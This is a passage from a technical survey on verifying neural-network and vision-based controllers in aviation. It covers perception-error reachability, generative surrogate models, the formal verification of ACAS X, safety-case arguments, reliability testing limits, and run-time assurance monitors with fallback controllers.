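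$$V(x,t) = \min\Big(l(x),\; \min_{e}\, V\big(x + f(x, \pi(x+e))\,\Delta t,\; t+\Delta t\big)\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller, which acts on the wrong state $x+e$, and $f$ gives the aircraft's motion from the true state $x$. As the time step shrinks, this becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. A starting state is safe if $V$ is positive there.

The aircraft starts on the centerline at 5 meters per second and has to stay within 10 meters of it for 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues ran the network on simulated runway images and chose limits wide enough to contain a given share of its errors. They proved the aircraft safe with limits that contain 99.68 percent of the errors, but with limits that contain 99.7 percent, the aircraft can leave the runway under the same controller.

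The proof does not cover the remaining errors, which are the largest ones. If the network reads one image a second and its errors are independent, about 6 percent of 20-second runs contain at least one error outside the limits. Lin and colleagues respond that engineers can always choose limits wide enough for every error that occurs in service, although this makes the analysis more pessimistic. That does not work for the original controller, because the proof fails before the limits are wide enough to cover even the errors on the test images. Changing the two numbers in the steering rule helped, and some of the new controllers were safe with limits that covered 99.7 percent of errors.

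Within the limits, however, the analysis is very cautious because it assumes the most harmful error at every moment. The failure at 99.7 percent therefore shows that a damaging sequence of errors exists, but not how likely it is. Random testing rarely finds such sequences. For the rover, 10,000 simulations from each grid point missed many of the unsafe states that the backward calculation found.

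The method also gave tighter results than set-based tools. In a simplified rover test, the region NNV marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. But the solver calculates $V$ numerically, using a grid of about a million points for the aircraft. Small errors can therefore make the unsafe region too large or too small, whereas an over-approximation can only make it too large.

### A generator in place of the camera

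Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from images in the training data. The training data were 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, showing a 200-meter stretch of one runway from a camera on the wing of a Cessna. The generator takes as input the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, for everything else that changes the image, which on this runway is mainly how much of a centerline dash is in view.

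Feeding the generator's image straight into the controller's network produces one larger network:

$$(p, \theta, z_1, z_2) \;\rightarrow\; \text{image} \;\rightarrow\; (\hat{p}, \hat{\theta}) \;\rightarrow\; \phi$$

It has four inputs instead of 128, each with a known range, so ordinary verification tools can handle it. Most of these tools do not support the type of network used for the first generator, so the team trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce the first generator's images.

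They divided positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each 17 centimeters by about half a degree. For every cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angle over all values of the latent variables. They then worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing, as Julian and Kochenderfer had done for collision avoidance. From any position on the runway and any heading within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the center. The tool could not prove that an aircraft starting near the edge and pointing outwards stays on the runway, probably because the aircraft has no room to turn.

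This proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others. To measure this gap, Katz and colleagues found the generator's closest match to each training image and calculated the distance between the two, counting a change of one pixel from white to black as 1. The worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. They also used this measure to detect a failed generator that had learned to draw only the gaps between centerline dashes.

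This only partly answers the objection, because the comparison uses the training images and cannot show how well the generator would perform on a wet runway, at dusk or at another airport. The team also narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 because images near its ends had visible flaws. This removed 36 percent of the latent space but barely worsened the match to the training images.

Similar images also do not guarantee similar steering. *GUARDIAN* (2026) simulates a comparable taxiing aircraft and makes tiny changes to its images that are designed to cause harm. The aircraft can leave its safety limits even when no pixel changes by more than 0.021. For an 8 × 16 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, this means the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images is at most 0.24.

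Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, later improved both halves of the method and verified the same generator and controller with less over-approximation. They tracked how the steering angle depends on the aircraft's position and followed each set through two steps before rounding it to whole cells. The final region shrank from 661 cells to 240. They concede that a safe result with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, but argue that it offers more than simulation and tests.

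Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) aim to build a better generator in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Their latent variables stand for physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of latent values corresponds to a range of conditions an engineer can name. Their model has about as many parameters as the ReLU generator, but its typical pixel error on unseen taxiing images was 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the ReLU generator.

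For taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues measured only image quality. They tested their verification procedure on a car's emergency braking system, where it settled all 10,000 cells of the problem. The method of Cai and colleagues had left 39 percent of those cells undecided. The verification took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. All the images came from simulators, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee linking their model to a real camera.

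### A table of errors in place of the network

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet does the same job with much larger images. It has 24 layers and takes in color pictures of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran the network on 11,108 labeled images from Boeing, counted its mistakes, and used the counts in place of both the camera and the network. They did not try to verify the network itself, so its size makes no difference to their method.

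They divided the distance from the centerline into five bands and the heading into three, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees of the taxiway's direction. For the heading, the counts give these probabilities:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

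A second table does the same for position. At each step, the model draws an estimate from each table, the controller selects whether to go straight or turn, and the aircraft moves to a new band. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, defined as being more than 8 meters from the centerline, or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

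The chance of failure within the first two steps can be calculated by hand. An aircraft on the centerline with a straight heading should keep flying straight, but according to the published tables it does so only 61 percent of the time. It turns right 27 percent of the time and left 12 percent. After a needless right turn, it has a 3.7 percent chance of turning right again, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. The modeled aircraft therefore has about a 1 percent chance of failing within two steps. Part of that risk comes from the coarse model, in which a single turn always moves the heading by a whole band.

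The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the images used to estimate them. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are a representative sample and that conditions do not change over time. They also calculated confidence intervals to account for sampling error, but could do so for no more than four steps within a two-hour limit.

Those intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but by a standard statistical rule, the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 1 in 700.

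Three members of the team returned to the question of representative data with new colleagues. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the Boeing images by lighting. TaxiNet's heading estimate was right in 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. They built a separate table for each and calculated the highest probability of failure over 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts centered and straight at least 90 percent of the time:

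| Lighting, first 20 steps | Lighting, last 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images in one table | All images in one table | 30.7% |

The combined table overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. Its result depends mostly on how many dark pictures were in the collection. Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for light and dark periods in any order, but it rises quickly and reaches 97 percent after ten periods of 20 steps. They warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously because the model is so simplified.

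Separate tables help only with conditions that somebody has thought of and photographed. Even with them, the model still draws a new error at every step, whereas a shadow or a skid mark can mislead the network in the same way for several images in a row. The worst-case analysis by Lin and colleagues covers such runs of errors, as long as each error stays within the limits.

### Landing by markings of known size

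Vision-based landing systems commonly work in three stages. One network finds the runway and crops the image around it, a second locates features such as the runway's corners, and a geometric calculation uses these to estimate the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation). *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that a mistake in the first stage affects the other two. If the crop cuts off a corner of the runway, the second network cannot find it.

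Conformal prediction, the technique in that paper's title, uses labeled images to set a safety margin around the network's answer. The margin is wide enough to contain the correct answer in, say, 95 percent of new cases, provided the new images resemble the labeled ones. Outsiders can rarely check whether they do. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which introduces a public set of runway images, points out that landing studies typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator, and seldom describe in detail the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

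Runways are easier to model than most scenes because international standards fix the shape of their markings. Engineers can therefore calculate what a camera should see instead of training a generator. In the simplest camera model, an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears $fW/Z$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 250$, markings 30 meters across appear 25 pixels wide from 300 meters away. If each edge can be off by half a pixel, the true distance lies between 288 and 313 meters. From 100 meters away, the same uncertainty gives a range less than 3 meters wide.

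In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use this geometry to train a network that estimates the camera's pose with a certified limit on its error. They note that work on controllers that tolerate perception errors usually assumes such a limit without deriving it. A derived limit could replace the test-image percentages in an analysis like that of Lin and colleagues. The limit holds only if the whole marking is visible, different poses produce distinguishable images, and no more than a set number of pixels are wrong.

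*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) calculates the pose without a trained network. The method divides all possible poses into boxes in advance and works out which pixels the marking could light up from each box. When an image arrives, the software discards every box from which it could not have been taken and narrows the rest. For all 100 simulated landing images, the remaining set contained the true pose.

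On average, that set filled between 0.16 and 0.64 percent of the original volume, depending on the marking. But a pose has six dimensions, so even if all six ranges shrank equally, each would still be at least a third of its original width. The calculation took two to three seconds per image, during which an airliner on approach at 70 meters per second covers 150 to 200 meters. Ladner and colleagues expect a faster programming language and graphics processors to speed it up.

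The guarantee from Ladner and colleagues also depends on a limit that comes from data. Their method assumes that the camera detects every edge of the marking and that noise affects no more than a set number of pixels elsewhere. They set that number at 1 percent of all pixels after examining the noise in their only test with real images, 138 pictures of a road-vehicle warning sign. They acknowledge that bad weather can hide the marking, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

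## From proofs to a safe system: the argument step by step

A proof about a network or a closed loop supports a claim about an aircraft only as one step in a longer argument. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The proved properties together exclude the hazard.
2. Each property holds of the model.
3. The system that flies matches the model.
4. Operation stays within the conditions that the proofs assume.
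5. The remaining risk meets the safety target.

Verification tools establish only that the properties hold for the model. An authority would want separate evidence that the flying system, including its sensors, compiled code and processors, matches that model. The argument also depends on premises about the choice of properties, the flight conditions and the remaining risk, any of which could be false even if the proof is correct.

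### From a hazard to requirements

Engineers start from the hazard, here a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and work out how each part of the system could contribute to it. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, proposes this breakdown for collision avoidance on airliners:

| Failure | Severity |
|---|---|
| The system stops working and the crew gets a warning | Minor |
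| An advisory gives the wrong guidance | Hazardous |
| No advisory comes when the crew needs one | Hazardous |
| An advisory comes when there is no conflict | Major |

A set of proved properties has to cover both missed alerts and false ones. A network that always orders a turn never misses an alert, but it gives a false one whenever no turn is needed. False alerts also add to the collision risk, because crews who get many of them may ignore a real one.

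A requirement can also conflict with protection against other hazards to the aircraft. EASA's proposal blocks "descend" advisories below about 1,100 feet above the ground and gives stall and terrain warnings priority over collision advisories. A network proven to always advise a descent when the intruder is above would therefore be defective near the ground.

### Contracts between components

Once engineers have the requirements, they can give each component a contract that states what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. Suppose two aircraft are flying level and their instruments show the same altitude. Four illustrative contracts are enough to keep them apart. The figures for the pilot come from the standard model that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines for evaluating these systems.

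| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker | The intruder's transponder replies | Altitude difference correct to within 50 feet |
| Controller | Altitude difference correct to within 50 feet | "Climb" at least 15 seconds before horizontal separation is lost |
| Pilot | The advisory is audible | Responds within 5 seconds, accelerating at $g/4$ to a climb of 1,500 feet per minute |
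| Airplane | It is well below its maximum altitude | It can sustain that climb |

After the pilot's delay, ten seconds remain. The airplane takes 3.1 seconds to reach its climb rate of 25 feet per second, gaining 39 feet, and climbs another 172 feet in the other 6.9 seconds. Even if the intruder is 50 feet higher than measured, the gap is 161 feet, so there is no NMAC.

In general, let component $i$ have assumption $A_i$ and guarantee $G_i$, let $E$ stand for what engineers assume about the environment, and let $S$ mean that no collision occurs. The component proofs add up to a system proof if

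$$E \wedge \bigwedge_{j \ne i} G_j \Rightarrow A_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad\qquad E \wedge \bigwedge_i G_i \Rightarrow S$$

Another component or the environment must satisfy each assumption. In a feedback loop, the controller relies on the tracker, which follows motion that the controller commands. This dependence is circular, but the reasoning is valid if each guarantee depends only on assumptions about earlier moments, because engineers can then prove the guarantees by induction over time.

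Contracts keep the individual proofs small because a network verifier has to check only the controller's row. According to *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015), the avionics company Rockwell Collins has developed compositional methods for verifying models of whole system architectures.

The example above also depends on the intruder staying level, which nothing in the table guarantees. If the intruder's pilot climbs at the same moment and the same rate, the aircraft gain no vertical separation and collide, even though all four components meet their contracts.

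An assumption of this kind failed over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, when an airliner and a cargo jet collided and 71 people died. The aircraft's TCAS units had coordinated as designed, giving one crew an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. But an air traffic controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed, and both aircraft descended. The coordination worked only if both crews followed their advisories, and the rules at the time did not consistently give advisories priority over controllers' instructions.

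ICAO procedures now do, but the TCAS logic also needed changing. *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organization, explains that the TCAS version then in use behaved very poorly when two aircraft climbed or descended together and one crew did not respond. Europe therefore made a revised version mandatory.

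No theorem shows that a list of assumptions is complete. Contracts turn part of this problem into a routine check, because engineers can take each written assumption and look for the component or procedure that guarantees it. A closed-loop tool will also expose the collision above if its model lets the intruder climb, but neither method catches behavior that nobody wrote down.

Contracts also show where the evidence is limited. EUROCONTROL tested the advisory logic of ACAS Xa on encounters equivalent to billions of flight hours, but its tracker was validated on only tens of thousands of hours of data. Two recent faults in TCAS equipment involved tracking and surveillance and took more than a year to find and correct.

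### Unsafe advisories in the ACAS X table

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues divided the problem this way for the lookup table itself in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They worked with the FAA's development team on a late version of ACAS Xa. Teuber and colleagues later built on this approach to check neural networks.

For each advisory, they defined a safe region, meaning all intruder positions for which the advisory prevents an NMAC if the pilot follows it. Take a "climb" advisory, and measure all vertical motion relative to the intruder. The ownship starts with vertical speed $v$ and accelerates at $a$ until it reaches the advised speed $v_f$. The lowest path that a compliant pilot can fly is then

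$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{until } v_f \text{ is reached}\\[4pt] v_f t - \dfrac{(v_f - v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

The advisory is safe if this path is more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a system which issues only safe advisories never allows an NMAC. The proof assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that does not turn. They also derived a version for pilots who react late.

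The remaining task was to check that the table issues only safe advisories, which took a little arithmetic at each of the 648.6 billion grid points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, either the table's advisory was safe or no safe advisory existed at 97.7 percent of the points. At the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory could lead to an NMAC although a safe one existed. With no delay, the share of such unsafe points was 2.4 percent.

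In one of these cases, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate, and 4,000 feet away horizontally, closing at 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, the aircraft would cross altitudes and be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when the horizontal distance reached zero 22 seconds later. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The ownship levels off after gaining 155 feet and the intruder descends 1,111 feet, which leaves a vertical gap of 66 feet at that point. The developers traced this behavior mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing and began to correct them.

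Many of the 15 billion points are probably false alarms, because the safe regions require an advisory to remain safe if the pilot follows it forever, while the real system can strengthen or reverse it a second later. The percentages are not probabilities, because the grid is finer where encounters are more dangerous and traffic does not visit all points equally often. The 97.7 percent figure does not prove that the rest of the table is safe, because it includes states that no advisory can save and covers only grid points. The software interpolates the scores between grid points, and Jeannin and colleagues show that an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without scoring best at any corner.

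Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) accounts for follow-up advisories. *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues) describes the method used for an independent evaluation of the final version. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently.

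### When flight leaves the assumptions

The safe regions usually assume that the pilot starts to comply within five seconds and accelerates at $g/4$ or more. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023) collects measurements showing that real crews often do neither. Around 20 large US airports, crews responded to 62 percent of "climb" and "descend" advisories, excluding parallel approaches. In 10 percent of a European sample of 1,176 advisories of all kinds, the crew had ignored the advisory or done the opposite eight seconds after the alert. In recordings of 79 further cases, the average delay was close to five seconds, so perhaps half the crews responded later than the proof allows. Most also accelerated less than the standard model assumes.

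Pilots sometimes have good reason not to follow an advisory. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, the most common explanation was that the crew could see the other aircraft.

Traffic can also violate the proofs' assumptions, which usually include a single intruder. MIT Lincoln Laboratory found in archived radar data that encounters with several aircraft were more frequent than expected, though still rarer than encounters with one. EUROCONTROL puts simultaneous advisories against two intruders at under 1 percent of the total, and it had too few European examples to build a reliable statistical model of them.

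Conditions also change over the years. Since the previous European traffic models were built, airliners have begun to fly higher and to descend at more varied speeds, and direct routes have replaced many fixed crossing points. A proof stays valid, but it may apply to less and less of the traffic.

Engineers can widen the assumptions, but the proof may then fail, as Julian and Kochenderfer found when they allowed pilots a three-second delay. Engineers can also keep operation within the proof's assumptions. EASA's proposal notes that connecting the advisories to the autopilot removes the crew's delay, and a monitor can detect when flight leaves the proved conditions. This is the strongest option for assumptions about the ownship. Engineers cannot make an intruder fly straight, so for assumptions about other traffic they have to estimate how often the assumption fails and add the result to the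 remaining risk.

### The sum for the remaining risk

Let $\lambda$ be how often a kind of situation arises per flight hour and $p$ the probability that it ends in a collision. Then

$$\text{collision rate} = \lambda_{\text{proved}}\,p_{\text{proved}} + \lambda_{\text{unproved}}\,p_{\text{unproved}}$$

A perfect proof reduces the first term to zero and does nothing to the second. Suppose that unproved conditions arise once in 10,000 flight hours and that one in a hundred of these cases ends in a collision:

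$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

One collision in a million hours is a thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures. To meet the limit, unproved conditions would have to arise at most once in 10 million hours, or lead to a collision at most once in 100,000 cases.

Measured figures can replace the first of these invented numbers. In core European airspace, crews receive an advisory about once in 7,259 flight hours. If they ignore or oppose one in ten, the assumption about the pilot fails about once in 73,000 hours. If we keep the invented figure that one in a hundred of these failures ends in a collision, there would be a collision every 7 million hours, or about ten a year among the world's jets. Jets don't collide that often, so the true share must be far smaller, presumably because most advisories concern aircraft that would have missed each other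 anyway. The estimated collision rate depends almost entirely on $p_{\text{unproved}}$, for which a proof provides no evidence.

The target also depends on what counts as a failure. EASA proposes to treat a wrong or missing advisory as hazardous, with a normal limit of one in 10 million flight hours, although it may agree to a different figure. Engineers may assume that another aircraft could be present once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route. If design errors were the only cause of failure, the controller could fail in at most one encounter in a million near airports and one in 50,000 en route to meet that limit.

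The main objection to any such sum is that nobody can estimate how often unforeseen conditions will occur. For design errors, aviation relies on a strict development process and other barriers, such as air traffic control, rather than on a number. DO-178C offers no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data because their results did not deserve confidence, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Aviation's approach is weaker for a neural network because nobody can trace its weights to requirements.

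### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of flying $t$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, engineers need a failure-free run long enough that a worse system would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

$$t = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

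All the world's jet airliners together would need about 40 years to fly that far. The software could not change during that time, because correcting it would create a new program and restart the count.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

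They also ruled out two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 98 percent after programmers removed one bug and 0.08 percent after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and at ten inputs per second the last one would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

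The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is even less reason to assume independent failures in networks trained on the same lookup table.

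Butler and Finelli's argument also applies to formally verified software. Experiments cannot show that such software fails at most once in a billion hours, or that it is more reliable at that level than software built another way. The case for preferring proof in such systems therefore has to rest on reasoning about what the proof covers.

### Statistical certificates for networks

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes sampling the network directly instead of flying it. It describes a two-stage certificate modeled on aviation. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool called RoMA then estimates whether the network meets that limit.

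RoMA makes small random changes to an input, runs the network on each changed version, and records the highest score given to any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, rescales them if they do not, and calculates how often a wrong answer's score would cross a set threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs. The method does not need access to the network's weights, and the computation it needs depends little on the network's structure. On ACAS Xu networks, it came within 1 percent of the exact failure probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while an exact count took hours.

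That precision is far too low for aviation's strictest limits. An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than one in a billion. Assuming a normal distribution does not solve the problem, because one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, and a practical number of samples gives almost no information about the curve's true shape that far out. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution.

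The averaging step has a similar limit. gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which an average of $n$ random scores between 0 and 1 lies within a margin $m$ of the true value with 95 percent confidence if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2m^2}$$

For a margin of 0.01, about 18,000 samples are enough. A margin of one in a billion takes nearly two billion billion.

α,β-CROWN has verified properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so Levy and Perl's argument that proof is impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons is no longer true in general. Sampling is still useful where a proof fails or nobody can write down the property. It also estimates how common failures are, which a counterexample does not. But the estimate holds for the inputs the tool draws, and random draws can miss rare failures that a directed search finds quickly, as Bak and Tran's backward search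 did.

### Encounter models and risk ratios

In practice, engineers judge collision avoidance systems by simulating them in realistic traffic. They build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other, and draw millions of encounters from it. The main measure is the risk ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{probability of a collision with the system}}{\text{probability of a collision without it}}$$

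Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in a collision without the system. With the system, 60 of these still end in a collision, and so do 15 encounters that would have been harmless without it. The risk ratio is 75/1,000, or 7.5 percent, of which 6 percentage points are unresolved risk and 1.5 are induced risk.

EUROCONTROL used this method to compare a revised ACAS Xa with the current TCAS. Its analysts started from 12 million flight hours of European radar data and selected 22,876 encounters in which the aircraft came close horizontally. They counted how often features such as speeds, climb rates and turns occurred together in these encounters, then generated new encounters with the same statistics. They always set the horizontal distance at the closest point below 500 feet, so only the vertical gap decided the outcome. This works because both systems advise only climbs and descents. It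 would not work in the same way for ACAS Xu, because the turns it advises change the horizontal distance.

Because the simulations skipped uneventful flying, they were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, ten times what a direct test would need. But the extra hours contain only recombinations of what the radars recorded. EUROCONTROL warns that a single type of encounter missing from the model could dominate the real risk, and recommends monitoring the system in service.

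ACAS Xa reduced collision risk by 16 to 24 percent compared with TCAS when pilots followed the standard response, and by about 47 percent when one pilot did not respond. It also issued about 60 percent fewer advisories. It did slightly worse than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, and in some encounters it caused a near mid-air collision (NMAC). EUROCONTROL judged that the benefits outweighed these drawbacks and recommended accepting ACAS Xa.

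The comparison may flatter the newer system. Conventional studies simulate a pilot who responds perfectly and one who never responds, then average the two:

$$P = q\,P_{\text{responds}} + (1-q)\,P_{\text{never}}$$

where $q$ is the share of pilots who respond. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* instead varied the pilot's delay and strength of response at random, along with the sensor errors. The resulting collision probabilities were often higher than the conventional ones, and the conventional method understated the risk more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Pilots who did not respond mattered much more than the choice between the two systems.

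By the same formula, a proof that covers only pilots who follow advisories can contribute little. Suppose the collision probability in dangerous encounters is 1 percent when the pilot responds and 10 percent otherwise (both figures are invented). If 62 percent respond, the average is 4.4 percent, and a controller proved perfect for every pilot who responds would lower it only to 3.8 percent. EUROCONTROL says more generally that better logic brings only a secondary improvement while crews follow advisories poorly.

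### Never collides, or no worse than before

Proofs and risk ratios set different standards. A proof aims to show that, within stated assumptions, the system never allows a collision it could have avoided. No system can prevent every collision, because some encounters begin too late for any maneuver to help. A single counterexample disproves the claim, however rare the encounter. Unlike a risk ratio, a proof does not depend on how often each encounter occurs, so it still holds when traffic changes within the assumptions.

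To be admitted, ACAS Xa had to meet EUROCONTROL's standard of performing no worse than TCAS on average and not seriously worse in any area. A real system can meet this standard, and requiring perfection would keep a less safe system in service. EUROCONTROL estimates that over the ten years or so that a version of collision avoidance equipment is in use, it prevents about two collisions in Europe and one still happens.

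But an average can hide a serious defect. In simulation, the compressed ACAS Xu networks had slightly fewer NMACs than the table, so they would count as no worse on that measure. Yet Bak and Tran found that networks of the same design can turn an ownship back into an intruder's path.

The ACAS X program used both standards for different purposes. Its developers investigated formal counterexamples as faults and used them in stress tests, but they based the case for acceptance on simulation. Developers could check a neural network in the same two ways. They could use a risk ratio to measure its overall performance and try to prove that, within the modeled conditions, it never turns a safe encounter into a collision, though the prototype ACAS Xu networks would fail this second check.

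## Run-time monitors and fallback controllers

Proofs about a network usually get harder as the network grows, and engineers have to repeat them after every retraining. A rival strategy, run-time assurance, leaves the network largely unproved and proves the parts that guard it. The name refers to the fact that some of the checking happens during the flight. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the proof about the guard does not depend on how the main controller works, so it gets no harder when the controller becomes more complex and remains valid when engineers replace the controller.

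### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

The usual design is the Simplex architecture. The network flies the aircraft while a monitor watches the aircraft's state and the network's commands. A switch sends the aircraft either the network's command or one from a simpler, trusted fallback controller. The fallback does not have to do the network's job, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For example, a drone's network might plan an efficient route through a city, while its fallback only makes the drone stop and hover.

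In the traditional Simplex architecture, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the network and retrain it after an unsafe command. If the switch returns control too readily, the two controllers can alternate rapidly and wear out the actuators. Designers can prevent this by making the fallback keep control until the aircraft meets a separate release condition.

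The standards organization ASTM International describes this design for aircraft in its standard F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft and, according to NASA slides, grew out of NASA's research on drones with several monitors. The second edition (2021) applies to aircraft systems generally. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative or a complement to design-time assurance, the usual process of finding errors before flight. Its appendices cover a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts a drone's flight control.

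*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* relaxes the demands on the network. The components that guard it must still meet the design assurance level that the safety assessment sets, according to the scope given by AI Standards Hub.

### When to hand over

Let $E$ be the set of unsafe states, and let $S$ be the set of states from which the fallback, if it takes control immediately, keeps the aircraft out of $E$ for all time. A vehicle can be in neither set, as in Hobbs and colleagues' example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer stop in time.

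The monitor cannot wait until the aircraft reaches the edge of $S$, because a handover takes time. Let $\delta$ be the longest delay between one check and the moment when a takeover ordered at the next check takes effect. It includes the interval between checks, the time to detect the danger and the time to switch. Let $R_t(x)$ be all the states that the aircraft can reach from state $x$ in time $t$, whatever the network commands. The network may keep control only if

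$$R_t(x) \subseteq S \quad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le \delta$$

If the condition fails at a check, the monitor orders a takeover. If it holds, the aircraft will still be in $S$ when a takeover ordered at the next check takes effect, so the fallback can then keep it safe no matter how the network chose its commands.

For example, suppose an aircraft at height $h$ descends at speed $v$ towards flat ground, and the fallback pulls up with upward acceleration $a$. The pull-up uses $v^2/(2a)$ of height before the descent stops. During the delay, the network might steepen the descent with downward acceleration $b$. The network may therefore keep control only if

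$$h > v\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}b\delta^2 + \frac{(v + b\delta)^2}{2a}$$

The first two terms are the height lost during the delay, and the last is the height lost in the pull-up. With a descent at 30 meters per second and a pull-up at 10 meters per second squared, the required heights are:

| Delay (s) | Network holds its descent rate | Network steepens at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 m | 45 m |
| 0.5 | 60 m | 68 m |
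| 1 | 75 m | 94 m |

If the designers ignored a half-second delay and handed over control at 45 meters, the aircraft could hit the ground at about 22 meters per second.

### Checking the fallback in flight

In one dimension, a formula describes $S$. For a real aircraft, the set is often too complicated to compute in advance, so the monitor simulates the fallback during the flight. The simulation can stop once the simulated aircraft reaches a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as a drone hovering or an airplane circling in clear airspace. Hobbs and colleagues caution that checking simulated points does not strictly prove that the motion between them is safe, so the monitor needs a finer time step or an extra margin.

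*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of proving in advance that the fallback is safe. In such designs, the fallback generates a new escape path at each step, and the monitor accepts it only if it is safe. If the new path fails the check, the aircraft can still follow the last one that passed. The paper applies the architecture to neural controllers for groups of F-16 aircraft and proves that it prevents collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

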